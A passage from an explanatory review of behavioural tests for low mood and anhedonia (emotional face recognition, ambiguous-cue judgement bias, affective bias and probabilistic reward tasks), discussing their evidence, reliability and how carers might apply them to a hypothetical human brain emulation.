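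Harmer proposes that the drugs first change how people process emotional information, and that mood changes later. Hales, Stuart and colleagues (2014) set out the theory in *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents*. In depression, altered brain chemistry biases what a person notices and remembers. Over time this builds up fixed negative beliefs, which reinforce the bias. Even after a drug corrects the bias, it would take weeks of ordinary experience to undo those beliefs.

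If the theory is right, people whose judgements shift early should be the ones who recover. Several small studies fit this prediction:

- *Neural and Behavioral Predictors of Treatment Efficacy on Mood Symptoms and Cognition*, a review from 2018, describes one study in which patients who got better at recognising happy faces in the first two weeks on citalopram or reboxetine later improved more. Changes for disgust and surprise predicted nothing.
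- *Cognitive neuropsychological theory of antidepressant action* describes another, in which better recognition of mildly happy faces after seven days of citalopram predicted response at eight weeks. The effect was evident in patients who felt they had adequate social support.
- Godlewska, Browning and colleagues (2016), in *Early changes in emotional processing as a marker of clinical response*, scanned 35 patients before and after a week on escitalopram. The brain's response to fearful and happy faces changed more in the 22 who went on to recover substantially than in the other 13.

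Treatments other than drugs may have similar effects. Sarrazin and colleagues gave 49 depressed patients 20 daily sessions of magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends pulses into the brain. The patients repeated the face task after about eight sessions. By then, the 33 whose depression scores would at least halve by the end of treatment had shifted towards positive errors, compared with the other 16 (*d* = 1.31). Measures based on accuracy and speed did not differ between the groups.

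That is a large effect, but the study had no sham-stimulation group, and symptoms had already improved by the second test. Adding the early changes in behaviour and brain activity to a statistical model raised the share of later improvement it explained from 19% to 52%, so these changes probably helped predict later improvement beyond what early symptom relief could. The behavioural score alone did not significantly predict how much each patient improved.

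In *Online behavioural activation during the COVID-19 pandemic decreases depression*, people who followed a talking treatment that encourages rewarding activities became less accurate at recognising negative faces than a control group after four weeks (*d* = 0.83), but no more accurate at recognising positive ones.

The drug findings fit the idea that bias contributes to mood, because the bias changed first. They do not prove it, since an effective treatment could change both separately, at different speeds. They also make the test harder to interpret in an emulation. If operators adjusted its simulated serotonin and it began to see faces as happier, its mood might not have changed.

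### The PReDicT trial

If early changes in face recognition predict recovery, doctors could use them to stop an ineffective drug sooner. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 913 patients in five European countries. The patients took the face task and filled in a depression questionnaire before starting an antidepressant, and again a week later. An algorithm used the changes in both to predict whether the drug would work.

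The researchers randomly assigned patients to guided or usual treatment. Doctors treating the guided group saw the prediction, and if it was unfavourable, the researchers advised them to change the treatment. After eight weeks, 55.9% of guided patients had at least halved their depression scores, against 51.8% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.56, so the trial did not show that guidance relieved depression.

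Some secondary results favoured guidance. Anxiety fell by 0.7 points more in guided patients on a 21-point scale, and their daily functioning was better at 24 weeks but not at 48. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* (Perić, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) found almost identical gains in health-related quality of life in the two groups, although guided patients in Britain and Germany reported larger gains on a broader measure of well-being. Several members of the trial team worked for, or owned shares in, the company that owns the algorithm, which is a reason to treat the favourable secondary results cautiously.

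The algorithm was right only 57.5% of the time. About 52% of patients responded under usual care, so a doctor who predicted a response for everyone would have been right nearly as often. Doctors changed the treatment of only 65% of patients with an unfavourable prediction, and they mostly raised the dose, which may not help.

PReDicT tested whether face scores and reported symptoms together predicted response to treatment, not whether changes in either caused it. Because it combined the two, it cannot show what the face scores alone contributed. It does suggest that a one-week change in face scores would be a poor basis for deciding whether a treatment was helping an individual emulation.

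### Training people to see happier faces

Researchers can test causation more directly by changing the bias and seeing whether mood changes. In emotion recognition training, people judge faces along a graded sequence, and the computer tells them after each answer whether they were right. For the treatment group, the computer counts as happy some ambiguous faces that the person had been calling unhappy, so the person's dividing line between happy and unhappy gradually moves. In *Feedback training induces a bias for detecting happiness or fear*, the new bias carried over to a different task, in which people chose among six emotion labels.

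*Effects of emotion recognition training on mood* (Adams, Penton-Voak and colleagues, 2013) sets out a plan for a randomised trial of 190 adults with many depressive symptoms. Participants would do the training or a control version on five consecutive days, and the researchers would follow them for six weeks. The team published the results in 2021. The training changed how participants labelled faces, and the change lasted all six weeks, but it did not reduce their depressive symptoms.

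This result is evidence against the idea that a bias in reading faces is, by itself, a major cause of low mood. It does not refute Harmer's theory, because antidepressants also affect memory and other kinds of emotional processing. People may also have learned a new rule for labelling photographs during the five sessions without changing how they read their friends' faces.

Carers are unlikely to cheer up an emulation by training it to label faces as happy. They might only spoil the test, because the emulation's answers would then reflect the training as well as its mood.

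### Faults that could imitate low mood

An emulation could do badly on the face task because it cannot perceive faces, has lost the words for emotions or has damage to the circuits that recognise expressions. Two controls can help to separate these faults. In one, testers ask about something other than emotion in the same photographs, and in the other, they replace the words with pictures.

| Fault | Identity or sex of the face | Emotion, with word labels | Emotion, with picture labels |
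|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty face perception | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lost emotion words | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Amygdala-like damage | Passes | Fails, perhaps mainly on fear | Fails, perhaps mainly on fear |

In the first control, the emulation identifies the sex of each face, as in the Alzheimer's study, or decides whether two photographs show the same person. Sarrazin and colleagues had people identify the sex of happy and fearful faces during brain scans, and Bland and colleagues asked people to judge a face's age. If the emulation fails this control, carers should not interpret its emotion scores.

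In the second control, the emulation doesn't choose a word but picks, from several reference photographs, the one with the same expression. If it succeeds with pictures but not with words, that would suggest a language fault, although low mood might produce a similar result. Milders and colleagues found that patients matched expressions as well as healthy people did and showed a bias only when they had to label the expressions. Removing the words might therefore remove the bias that carers want to measure.

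The direction of the errors could help distinguish low mood from a loss of emotion words. Low mood should push an emulation's answers towards sadness or away from happiness, whereas losing the words should produce scattered mistakes. Carers could also use the rating line from Jennings and colleagues, which requires only the emotion words "negative" and "positive", or symbols in their place.

The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that helps to process emotion. People with damage to both sides often have particular trouble recognising fear. An emulation with a similar fault might pass the identity test and still fail with both kinds of label. A sharp drop in accuracy for fear alone would suggest such damage rather than low mood. A general drop would be harder to interpret, because depression also lowers accuracy on several emotions.

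Patients with temporal lobe epilepsy are a rough human parallel, since their seizures begin in the region that contains the amygdala. *More Fixations in Static Facial Regions During Emotion Recognition Among TLE Patients* reports that patients without depression recognised 70% of moving expressions, compared with 58% for those with moderate depression. A difference linked to mood can apparently show up even in people with a brain disease. However, more severe disease might have caused both the depression and the errors, just as damage to an emulation might cause both.

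### No direct equivalent in animals

This task has no direct equivalent for animals. Robinson notes that animals may communicate emotion through their faces and bodies, but that this is unlikely to give researchers a practical laboratory test. Researchers who study rodents instead look for the same kind of bias with the ambiguous-cue and affective bias tests.

The resemblance has limits, because most rat studies have found that a single dose of a conventional antidepressant does not make the animals more optimistic about ambiguous tones. Longer treatment does, but the effect builds slowly, more like the change in how patients feel than the early change in how they read faces. Robinson suggests that the tests may depend on different brain processes, because a rat must learn what each tone means, whereas people respond to faces without training. An emulation that cannot perceive faces could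 still take the human versions of the tone tests, but these might not measure the same bias as the face tests.

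## Judging ambiguous cues and remembering rewards

The tone tests measure judgement bias, the tendency to treat an ambiguous cue as a sign of the better or the worse of two outcomes. A related test, the affective bias test, measures how mood during learning changes the later value of a reward. Researchers designed both for rats, so neither depends on words.

### The first experiment with rats

Hales and colleagues trace the method to an experiment that Harding, Paul and Mendl published in 2004. Rats learned to press a lever when they heard one tone, to get food, and to leave it alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of white noise. Some rats then moved to unpredictable housing, where on any day the cage might be tilted, the bedding damp or a strange rat inside. The others kept their usual routine. After nine days the researchers began playing tones between the two trained ones.

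The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever for the food tone and for the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also pressed less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two groups ate equally fast, drank similar amounts of sugar solution and were equally active, so poor appetite or sluggishness probably did not explain the result.

The experiment had only nine rats, and researchers could not tell whether a rat that did nothing expected the worse outcome or was just tired or uninterested. Later researchers added a second lever, so that the animal had to press one whichever outcome it expected. Hales and colleagues report that, with two levers, one study of unpredictable housing found no effect, while another found that weeks of bullying by other rats made the animals more pessimistic.

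More than 200 animal studies have since used judgement-bias tests, according to Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*. They cite two meta-analyses that support a general link between an animal's presumed mood and its judgements.

### Tones and circles for people

*Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans* (Aylward, Hales and colleagues, 2019) adapted a two-lever rat task for people. Participants heard a low tone (500 Hz) and a high tone (1000 Hz) and learned which key to press for each. A correct press won £1 for one tone and £4 for the other, and a wrong or slow press brought a delay of about three seconds. The main test had 40 trials each of the low tone, the high tone and a middle tone (750 Hz), in random order. The middle tone had no right answer, so the computer rewarded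 the £4 key on half of its trials and the £1 key on the other half. The score is the share of middle tones for which the person pressed the £4 key, which counts as the hopeful response.

The 47 healthy people gave the hopeful response 53% of the time. The 30 people with symptoms of a mood or anxiety disorder, none of them on medication, gave it 42% of the time (*d* = 0.73). Both groups were right on more than 93% of the trained tones, so poor hearing or poor learning does not explain the difference.

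With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person with symptoms would be less hopeful than a randomly chosen healthy person about 70% of the time. This is much better than the average result for face recognition, but it comes from one small study. Early estimates for face recognition were also large and later shrank. Larger samples have found only a weak link between this task and mood questionnaires. A single session is also noisy. About 21% of the time, someone who chose at random on the middle tones would press the £4 key 17 times or fewer out of 40, which is as low as the symptomatic group's average.

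Pike and colleagues used circles instead of tones. A small and a large circle signalled rewards of $1 and $4, and the ambiguous circle was exactly halfway between them in size. Fifty-eight people took the test twice, at least 14 days apart. The reliability of the hopeful share was about 0.48, the figure used earlier to calculate how far a score must move. In Aylward and colleagues' healthy group, the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. If both figures applied, and the original person chose hopefully 53% of the time, their emulation's score would have to fall by 34 points, to about 19%, before the drop counted as reliable. That drop is three times the difference between the healthy and symptomatic groups.

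### How the bias arises during a decision

Aylward and colleagues used reaction times to investigate where the bias comes from. Their drift diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each key, and the person presses a key when the total reaches that key's boundary. The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the total moves. If the drift rate is zero, the total moves without favouring either key, and if it is negative, the total tends to move towards the key for the smaller reward.

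If the total starts exactly halfway between the boundaries, the chance of a hopeful response is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*va*))

where *v* is the drift rate and *a* is the distance between the boundaries, in units that set the noise to 1. If *a* is 2, a drift rate of 0.06 gives 53% hopeful responses and one of −0.16 gives 42%.

A person could also favour the smaller reward because the total starts closer to that boundary. Their pessimistic responses would then be faster than their hopeful ones, whereas the two take about equally long if the drift rate is responsible. Aylward and colleagues found a difference in drift rate but not in starting point, which suggests that people with symptoms began to lean towards the smaller reward while judging the tone, not before the trial. Davidson and colleagues later found the same pattern with a different task.

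This distinction could help in testing an emulation. A fault that made it favour one key before hearing anything would probably show up in the starting point, whereas a gloomy reading of the tone should show up in the drift rate. But the drift rate adds almost nothing as a measure of the bias's strength, because it correlated at more than 0.98 with the simple share of hopeful responses.

Modelling did not generally make the scores more reliable either, though Pike and colleagues had hoped it would remove some of the noise. Most of the model's numbers were no more stable over two weeks than the simple share. A person's own model from one session predicted their choices in the other no better than the average model for the whole group. This is discouraging for carers with a single emulation, who need a measure that captures something lasting about the individual.

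### Stress and drugs in rodents

*Cognitive Bias Under Adverse and Rewarding Conditions* (Nguyen, Guo and Homberg, 2020) reviewed 20 rodent studies containing 79 comparisons. Stressed animals generally gave fewer hopeful responses, and some studies found that more interesting housing had the opposite effect. Tasks with tones had the best support. Tasks that used places in a maze gave contradictory results, partly because they measured how fast the animal approached, which depends on many things besides mood. Hunger can also distort results. Hales and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats stressed when young made more hopeful choices, perhaps because they weighed less and were more willing to gamble for the larger meal.

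The drug results were mixed. Three weeks of fluoxetine made rats more hopeful, but single doses of reboxetine, another antidepressant, tended to make them less so. Many studies were poorly reported. Only one gave a statistical justification for its sample size, and Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the outcomes were valid and reliable in 65% of the studies.

A newer experiment tested several drugs in 45 male mice. Lopez-Cruz, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Characterisation of a touchscreen-based task for assessing cognitive judgement bias in mice*, taught the animals to touch one pattern of lines for strawberry milkshake and to leave another pattern alone. They then added four blends of the two patterns. The results for single doses were:

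| Drug | Main chemical action | Touches to ambiguous patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | Raises noradrenaline and dopamine | More |
| Citalopram | Raises serotonin | No change |
| Fluoxetine | Raises serotonin | No change |
| Tetrabenazine, highest dose | Depletes dopamine and related transmitters | Fewer |

None of the drugs affected how well the mice told the two trained patterns apart. But mice on bupropion also touched the blank screen more often, so the drug may simply have made them more active. Tetrabenazine made mice more reluctant to touch the screen in general. Lopez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a mouse may hold back for reasons other than pessimism, a weakness the original rat experiment shared.

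Citalopram and fluoxetine are SSRIs, the most widely prescribed type of antidepressant. Their lack of effect fits the earlier finding that conventional antidepressants shift rats' judgements only after long treatment. If operators adjusted an emulation's simulated serotonin, this test might show no change for weeks, even if the adjustment would eventually help.

### How mood changes the memory of a reward

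In the affective bias test, a rat digs in a bowl of one material and finds a food pellet. On another day it finds an identical pellet in a different material. Before one of these experiences, the researchers change the rat's emotional state with a drug, a stressful event or a more stimulating cage. Each material gets two sessions, spread over four days. The rat then chooses between the two bowls 30 times, with food placed at random so that it learns little more about either. The score is

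choice bias = percentage of choices for the material learned in the altered state − 50

A rat that chooses that material 12 times out of 30 scores −10. It apparently values that pellet less, although both pellets were the same.

Hales and colleagues report that ten minutes of restraint followed by eight hours alone produced a negative bias, while eight hours in an enriched social setting produced a positive one. Single doses of several kinds of antidepressant also produced a positive bias, and drugs that can cause low mood or anxiety in people produced a negative one. Addictive drugs had no effect, which suggests that the test does not respond to everything that acts on the brain's reward system.

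The bias appeared even when the rats received the drug just after learning, so it may depend on how the brain stores the memory. Robinson also describes an experiment in which ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, removed an existing negative bias when rats received it shortly before choosing.

The test compares two states, so it is less useful for detecting lasting low mood. An emulation that was miserable all week would learn about both rewards while miserable and might show no preference. The test would work better for checking whether a change had helped. Carers could let the emulation earn rewards from one picture on ordinary days and equal rewards from another on days when a friend visited. Later, they could ask it to choose between the pictures. A preference for the second would suggest that the visits had improved its state, though nobody has used the test this way.

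A modified version may be more useful for testing a lasting state. The rat's state stays the same throughout, but one material hides a larger reward, and healthy rats later prefer that material. Robinson reports that rats failed to develop this preference after early adversity, or after long treatment with a stress hormone or either of two drugs linked to depression. Only the rats given the stress hormone also lost their preference for sugar water, so the others could apparently still enjoy a reward but did not learn to favour the better one.

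### The human version of the affective bias test

The human test of the same name is a different task that uses words. The closest match is an experiment in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues, 2024). Healthy volunteers watched a wheel of fortune that won or lost them a large sum, which made them happier or less happy. They then learned by trial and error how often each of several abstract shapes paid 2p. At least a day later, they chose between pairs of shapes without being told whether they were right.

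Pulcu and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 45 and 74 people. Participants learned equally well after a win and after a loss, but they later tended to favour shapes learned after a win, especially shapes that had often led to a win themselves. The evidence is modest because in the first study the overall preference was not statistically significant after one day (*p* = 0.08) but was after two (*p* = 0.014), and in the second it was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

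Two related experiments suggest that the effect depends on the person and their treatment. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, among people who were less emotionally stable, a win on the wheel made later rewards influence choices more, and a loss made them influence choices less. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, volunteers learned about some images before a win or loss of £7 to £9 and others after it, then chose between them. With SSRI treatment, a good mood affected what they learned.

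These experiments show that a brief change in mood can affect what people learn about rewards or how they later value them, but not that the test can detect depression. Volunteers who have just lost some money are not in lasting low mood, and Pulcu and colleagues tested no patients.

### Testing an emulation with little language

Neither kind of test requires the subject to name a feeling or understand an emotional word. People usually receive instructions, but rodents learn from the outcomes alone, and an emulation that had lost language might do the same, though it would probably need longer training. Aylward and colleagues' participants had 20 practice trials, whereas the mice took about 30 days to learn the two patterns reliably. Robinson suspects that long training makes rats respond partly out of habit, which could reduce the effect of mood on their judgements.

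Both tests also depend on memory, and the affective bias test requires the emulation to remember rewards from earlier days. If it cannot, it will choose between the bowls or pictures almost at random, which carers could mistake for a neutral mood.

#### Anxiety or low mood

A pessimistic score may reflect anxiety rather than low mood. Aylward and colleagues' symptomatic group included people with either condition, and Davidson and colleagues could not separate the two because people who scored high on one questionnaire tended to score high on the other. In an earlier version of the tone task that Sabherwal and colleagues describe, people who avoided an unpleasant noise instead of trying for money tended to be more anxious, even after the researchers allowed for depressed mood. *Application of Cognitive Bias Testing in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that an anxiety-inducing drug makes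 rats more pessimistic and that bright light, which they dislike, can do the same.

Brief fear may have less effect in people. Aylward and colleagues told 47 healthy volunteers that they might receive an electric shock at any moment. The volunteers' anxiety ratings rose from 1.6 to 4.9 out of 10, but their share of hopeful responses did not fall significantly (*p* = 0.06). This result does not rule out a small effect.

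Carers should therefore treat a pessimistic score as a possible sign of distress, but should not assume the distress is low mood. The test should use a large and a small reward rather than a reward and a punishment. Hales and colleagues found that rats avoiding a shock were pessimistic even under ordinary conditions, while rats working for a large or small reward were neutral. Using only rewards would also avoid frightening an emulation that might already be unhappy.

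#### A preference for one key

An emulation might favour one key because of a motor fault or an old habit. In the version Pike and colleagues used, each key kept the same meaning in both sessions, so a stable preference for one key could have looked like a stable judgement bias.

Tones can cause a similar problem. People hear pitch roughly by ratio, so 750 Hz sounds closer to 1000 Hz than to 500 Hz. Aylward and colleagues varied between participants which tone earned £4. This cancels the error in a group average but not in one emulation's score.

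Davidson and colleagues dealt with this by testing each person both ways. Their 516 participants judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and the direction that paid £4 switched halfway through. The ambiguous patches tilted too little for anyone to see. The table shows how the switch would separate mood from a key preference in three invented emulations.

| Emulation | Hopeful responses when left pays £4 | Hopeful responses when right pays £4 | Average |
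|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Favours the left key | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Pessimistic and favours the left key | 62% | 22% | 42% |

Carers who tested only with the right key paying £4 would think the second emulation more pessimistic than the first.

#### Learning what the ambiguous cue means

An ambiguous cue becomes less ambiguous each time the subject encounters it. Hales and colleagues note that an animal may learn to ignore the cue if it never brings a reward, and may respond from experience if it always brings the same reward. Rewarding responses at random slows this learning but does not prevent it.

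Rewarding the middle tone at random also favours the £4 key. That key pays on half the trials, so it earns £2 per trial on average, while the £1 key earns 50p. Aylward and colleagues treat an even split between the keys as the best response, but someone trying to earn the most should always press the £4 key. An emulation that worked this out would seem more cheerful with each session, whatever its mood. One with a damaged memory might never work it out and would look gloomy by comparison.

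Carers could limit the problem by presenting the ambiguous cue rarely and training the emulation on a new pair of cues for each session. Restoring a copy saved before the first test would remove the learning completely, but it would also return the emulation to its mood at the time of the save.

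## The probabilistic reward task

The probabilistic reward task measures how much past rewards change what a subject does, whereas the ambiguous-cue tests measure what a subject expects. People judge which of two very similar pictures they have just seen, and correct answers to one picture earn money more often than correct answers to the other. Over the session, healthy people on average come to favour the answer that earns money more often. Researchers treat a weak preference as a possible sign of anhedonia. The task doesn't require subjects to describe their feelings, and rats, mice and monkeys can do versions of it.

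### How the task works

Pizzagalli, Jahn and O'Shea (2005), in *Toward an Objective Characterization of an Anhedonic Phenotype*, adapted the task from one that other researchers had used with boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each trial has five steps:

1. A mark appears in the middle of the screen for 500 milliseconds.
2. A cartoon face without a mouth appears.
3. After another 500 milliseconds, a mouth appears on the face for 100 milliseconds. It is either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long.
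4. The person presses one key for the short mouth or another for the long one.
5. After some correct answers, a message announces a win of five cents. After all other answers, the person gets no feedback.

The session has three blocks of 100 trials and lasts about half an hour. Each block contains 50 short mouths and 50 long ones in shuffled order. Correct answers to one mouth, the "rich" stimulus, earn 30 rewards per block, while correct answers to the other, the "lean" stimulus, earn 10. The short mouth is rich for half of the participants and the long mouth for the rest. Participants know that not every correct answer earns a reward, but nobody tells them that correct answers to one mouth are rewarded three times as often.

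The computer follows a fixed list of trials to reward. If the person gets one of those trials wrong, the computer gives the reward after the next correct answer to the same mouth. In the 2005 study, students with many depressive symptoms and students with few both collected about 88 rewards for the rich mouth and 29 for the lean one, so a difference in bias between the groups could not have come from a difference in rewards.

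This rule also means that the bias earns people almost nothing. Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024) gave the task to depressed adults in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression* and found that their winnings depended on how well they told the mouths apart. The correlation between winnings and bias was −0.02 in one session and 0.01 in another. Someone who tells the mouths apart reliably could show no bias and still collect nearly every reward, so a weak bias does not always mean anhedonia, either in a person or in an emulation.

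### Two scores from four counts

Testers count the correct and wrong answers to each stimulus, and add 0.5 to each of the four counts so that the formulas still work if one of them is zero. They then calculate

response bias = ½ × log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean wrong) / (rich wrong × lean correct)]

discriminability = ½ × log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean correct) / (rich wrong × lean wrong)]

A bias of 0 means no preference, and a positive bias means the subject favours the rich answer. A discriminability of 0 means the subject performs at chance. These scales differ from the ones for emotional faces, where chance was 0.5.

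The table gives three invented subjects who each see 100 rich and 100 lean stimuli.

| Subject | Rich correct | Lean correct | Response bias | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the rich answer | 85 | 70 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Blunted bias | 78 | 77 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Cannot see the difference | 52 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the first subject, the four counts become 85.5 and 15.5 for the rich stimulus, and 70.5 and 30.5 for the lean one. The fraction in the bias formula is (85.5 × 30.5) / (15.5 × 70.5), or 2.39. Its logarithm is 0.38, and half of that is 0.19.

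The second subject tells the mouths apart about as well as the first but has hardly any bias, which is the pattern that researchers associate with anhedonia. The third subject's bias is equally low, but this subject either could not tell the mouths apart or was pressing keys at random, so the result is not evidence about mood. Carers who looked only at the bias would confuse the second and third subjects.

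A subject who always pressed the rich key would get a bias of 2.30 and a discriminability of 0, which would suggest a stuck response rather than normal sensitivity to reward. A subject who never made a mistake would get a bias of 0 and a discriminability of 2.30. An emulation might do this if its operators fed the pictures straight into its visual system without the blur of a real eye, in which case its lack of bias would not be evidence of how it responds to reward.

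The task only works if it is hard enough. Pizzagalli, Iosifescu and colleagues (2009) report in *Reduced hedonic capacity in major depressive disorder* that they chose the mouth lengths and the 100-millisecond display after extensive pilot testing, to keep people at about 75 to 85% correct. Operators could adjust the difference between the mouths until the emulation scored in that range or matched the original person's score.

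Chance also affects the bias score. If the second subject had no true preference and answered each trial independently, the score would fall between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of sessions with this many trials. The first subject's score of 0.19 is only slightly outside that range.

### Results in people with depression

The 2005 study tested 62 Harvard undergraduates. The bias rose from 0.09 in the first block to 0.21 in the third among the 21 with few depressive symptoms, but it did not rise among the 15 whose questionnaire scores suggested at least mild depression. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed or discriminability.

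Twenty-five of the students came back about five weeks later. Those whose bias had grown least in the first session tended to report more depressive symptoms at the second (*r* = −0.46). But among all the students, growth in bias was unrelated to scores on two longer questionnaires about physical and social pleasure (*r* = −0.06 for both), which is odd for a measure of anhedonia.

The 2009 study compared 23 unmedicated patients who had major depression with 25 healthy people. The patients had a lower bias, and the reported statistics imply an effect size of about *d* = 0.7. They answered more slowly (676 milliseconds on average, against 542) but told the mouths apart just as well.

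Pizzagalli and colleagues also looked at what the patients did after each kind of trial. After a reward for a rich answer, patients and healthy people were equally likely to mistake the next lean mouth for a rich one. After a correct rich answer that earned no reward, patients made this mistake less often than healthy people, although the evidence for this was borderline. After a reward for a lean answer, patients were more likely to miss a rich mouth. The patients seemed to respond normally to each reward but to lose track of which answer paid better in the long run.

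Within the patient group, the bias did not correlate significantly with self-reported anhedonia. However, patients with more anhedonia more often missed a rich mouth after an unrewarded rich answer (*r* = 0.52). This was one of eight such correlations, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

Larger studies have been less encouraging. Dillon and colleagues describe how their group's earlier work with 258 depressed adults found no difference in bias between depressed and healthy people. The depressed people won less money, but only because they were worse at telling the mouths apart. FORRT's replication database entry, *Toward an objective characterization of an anhedonic phenotype*, lists one attempt to repeat the 2005 study and records it as failed. In that attempt, Blain and colleagues found no significant link between depression and sensitivity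 to reward.

The largest recent study, *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Cheng, Moser and colleagues, 2025), recruited 726 people aged 13 to 31 and had usable data from 671. People with a current depressive disorder had a slightly lower bias than people with no psychiatric history (*t* = −1.99, *p* = 0.048). That implies an effect size of about 0.2, so a randomly chosen depressed person would have a lower bias than a randomly chosen healthy one only about 56% of the time. This was also one of nine comparisons, so a *p*-value that close to 0.05 is weak evidence.

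As in the patient study, but in a much larger sample, bias had no significant link with self-reported anhedonia. A carer should not expect an emulation's bias to match its reports of its own enjoyment, even if both measures are working.

The average bias in this sample was only 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores were bell-shaped, more than a third of the participants had no bias or favoured the lean answer. The "blunted" subject in the table would not have stood out. Most participants were also in their late teens or early twenties, and the first people to become emulations may be much older.

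Cheng and colleagues describe their effects as small or small to medium, and consistent with a 2020 meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues, *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*. The meta-analysis covered reward tasks in general, so it supports the idea that depression alters responses to reward more than it supports this particular score. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, a review of human and animal studies, notes that reward abnormalities in depressed patients have been too small to be useful for clinical prediction.

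### Why the bias is larger on fast answers

Dillon and colleagues divided each person's answers into the fastest 30% and the rest. On fast answers, people were more accurate than usual with rich mouths and less accurate with lean ones. On slower answers, the difference in accuracy was much smaller. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern.

The drift diffusion model from the tone test can explain this. Rewards move the starting point of the running total of evidence closer to the boundary for the rich answer before the mouth appears. When the total reaches a boundary early, it is therefore more likely to be the rich one. On slower trials, evidence from the mouth has had time to outweigh this head start.

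Let *z* be the starting point as a fraction of the distance from the lean boundary to the rich one. With drift rate *v* and boundary separation *a*, the chance of a correct answer to a rich stimulus is

*P* = (1 − e^(−2*vaz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

For a lean stimulus, 1 − *z* replaces *z*. If *va* is 1.27 and the total starts halfway, at *z* = 0.5, the subject gets 78% of both stimuli right, much like the second subject in the table. Moving the start modestly, to *z* = 0.6, is enough to change this to 85% of rich stimuli and 69% of lean ones, almost exactly like the first subject.

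Cheng and colleagues built a model in which the head start grows as the person learns how much each key pays:

*z* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*B* × *D*))

Here *D* is the difference between the learned values of the two keys, and *B* is how strongly that difference influences the starting point. If *D* is 0.4 and *B* is 1, *z* is 0.60. Halving *B* lowers *z* to 0.55, which would cut the response bias from about 0.20 to 0.10 if the drift rate stayed the same.

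Depressed participants had a lower *B* than healthy ones (*p* = 0.01), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they learned. The depressed participants apparently learned which key paid better but made less use of that knowledge. People who reported more anhedonia accumulated evidence slightly more slowly, but anhedonia explained less than 1% of the variation in speed.

Reward normally produces a starting bias towards one key in this task, whereas in the tone test such a bias could suggest a motor fault. Carers could again tell a learned preference from a sticky key by switching which answer earns more reward, this time in a later session.

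### Reward sensitivity and learning rate

A weak bias could arise because rewards matter less to the subject or because the subject learns from them more slowly. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate the two. In their model, the subject keeps a running expectation of how much an answer will pay and corrects it after each outcome:

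prediction error = *ρ* × reward − expectation

new expectation = old expectation + *ε* × prediction error

The reward is 1 if the answer paid and 0 if it did not. Reward sensitivity, *ρ*, is how much a reward is worth to the subject. The learning rate, *ε*, is how much of each error the subject uses to correct the expectation.

The table shows the average expectation for three invented subjects who start with an expectation of zero and are rewarded for 75% of their correct rich answers.

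| Subject | *ρ* | *ε* | After 20 correct rich answers | After 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Less sensitive to reward | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Slower to learn | 1 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The last two subjects look much alike early in the session, so only a long session can tell them apart. By the end, the slow learner has almost caught up, while the insensitive one has levelled off at half the typical value.

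Huys and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model, which allowed for people often being unsure which mouth they saw, to 392 sessions from six experiments. People who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity but no clear difference in learning rate. The six experiments included the student and patient studies described above, so this analysis partly reuses their data and does not independently confirm their results.

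Reward sensitivity and learning rate are also hard to estimate separately, because a change in one can partly compensate for a change in the other. When Huys and colleagues compared groups such as depressed and healthy people, a difference in reward sensitivity explained the data better than a difference in learning rate, but neither explanation was clearly better than assuming no difference.

Other tasks have produced conflicting results. In the learning task in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed people with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and, if anything, greater sensitivity to outcomes, the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, people with anhedonic traits did no worse than others at choosing among three uncertain options.

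One of the six experiments tested the effect of fear. About 80 healthy volunteers did a harder version of the task with electrodes on their necks, believing they might get a shock if they did poorly, though none of them did get one. The threat seemed to affect both reward sensitivity and learning rate, so an emulation that was frightened during the session might show a blunted bias even if it had no lasting low mood.

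Past depression, however, had no clear effect on either number. If this result holds up, the task differs from face recognition, where a bias can outlast the illness. An emulation of someone who had recovered from depression should then have a roughly normal response bias, though the evidence comes from 85 people.

These model-based estimates are too unstable to use for a single emulation. Dillon and colleagues fitted the same model separately to the odd and even trials from one session, and the agreement for reward sensitivity was about zero. Agreement between the first and second halves of the session was better, at about 0.5, but still poor. Estimates from the drift diffusion model were much more consistent, with agreement averaging 0.88 across both ways of splitting the trials.

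### Rats, mice and marmosets

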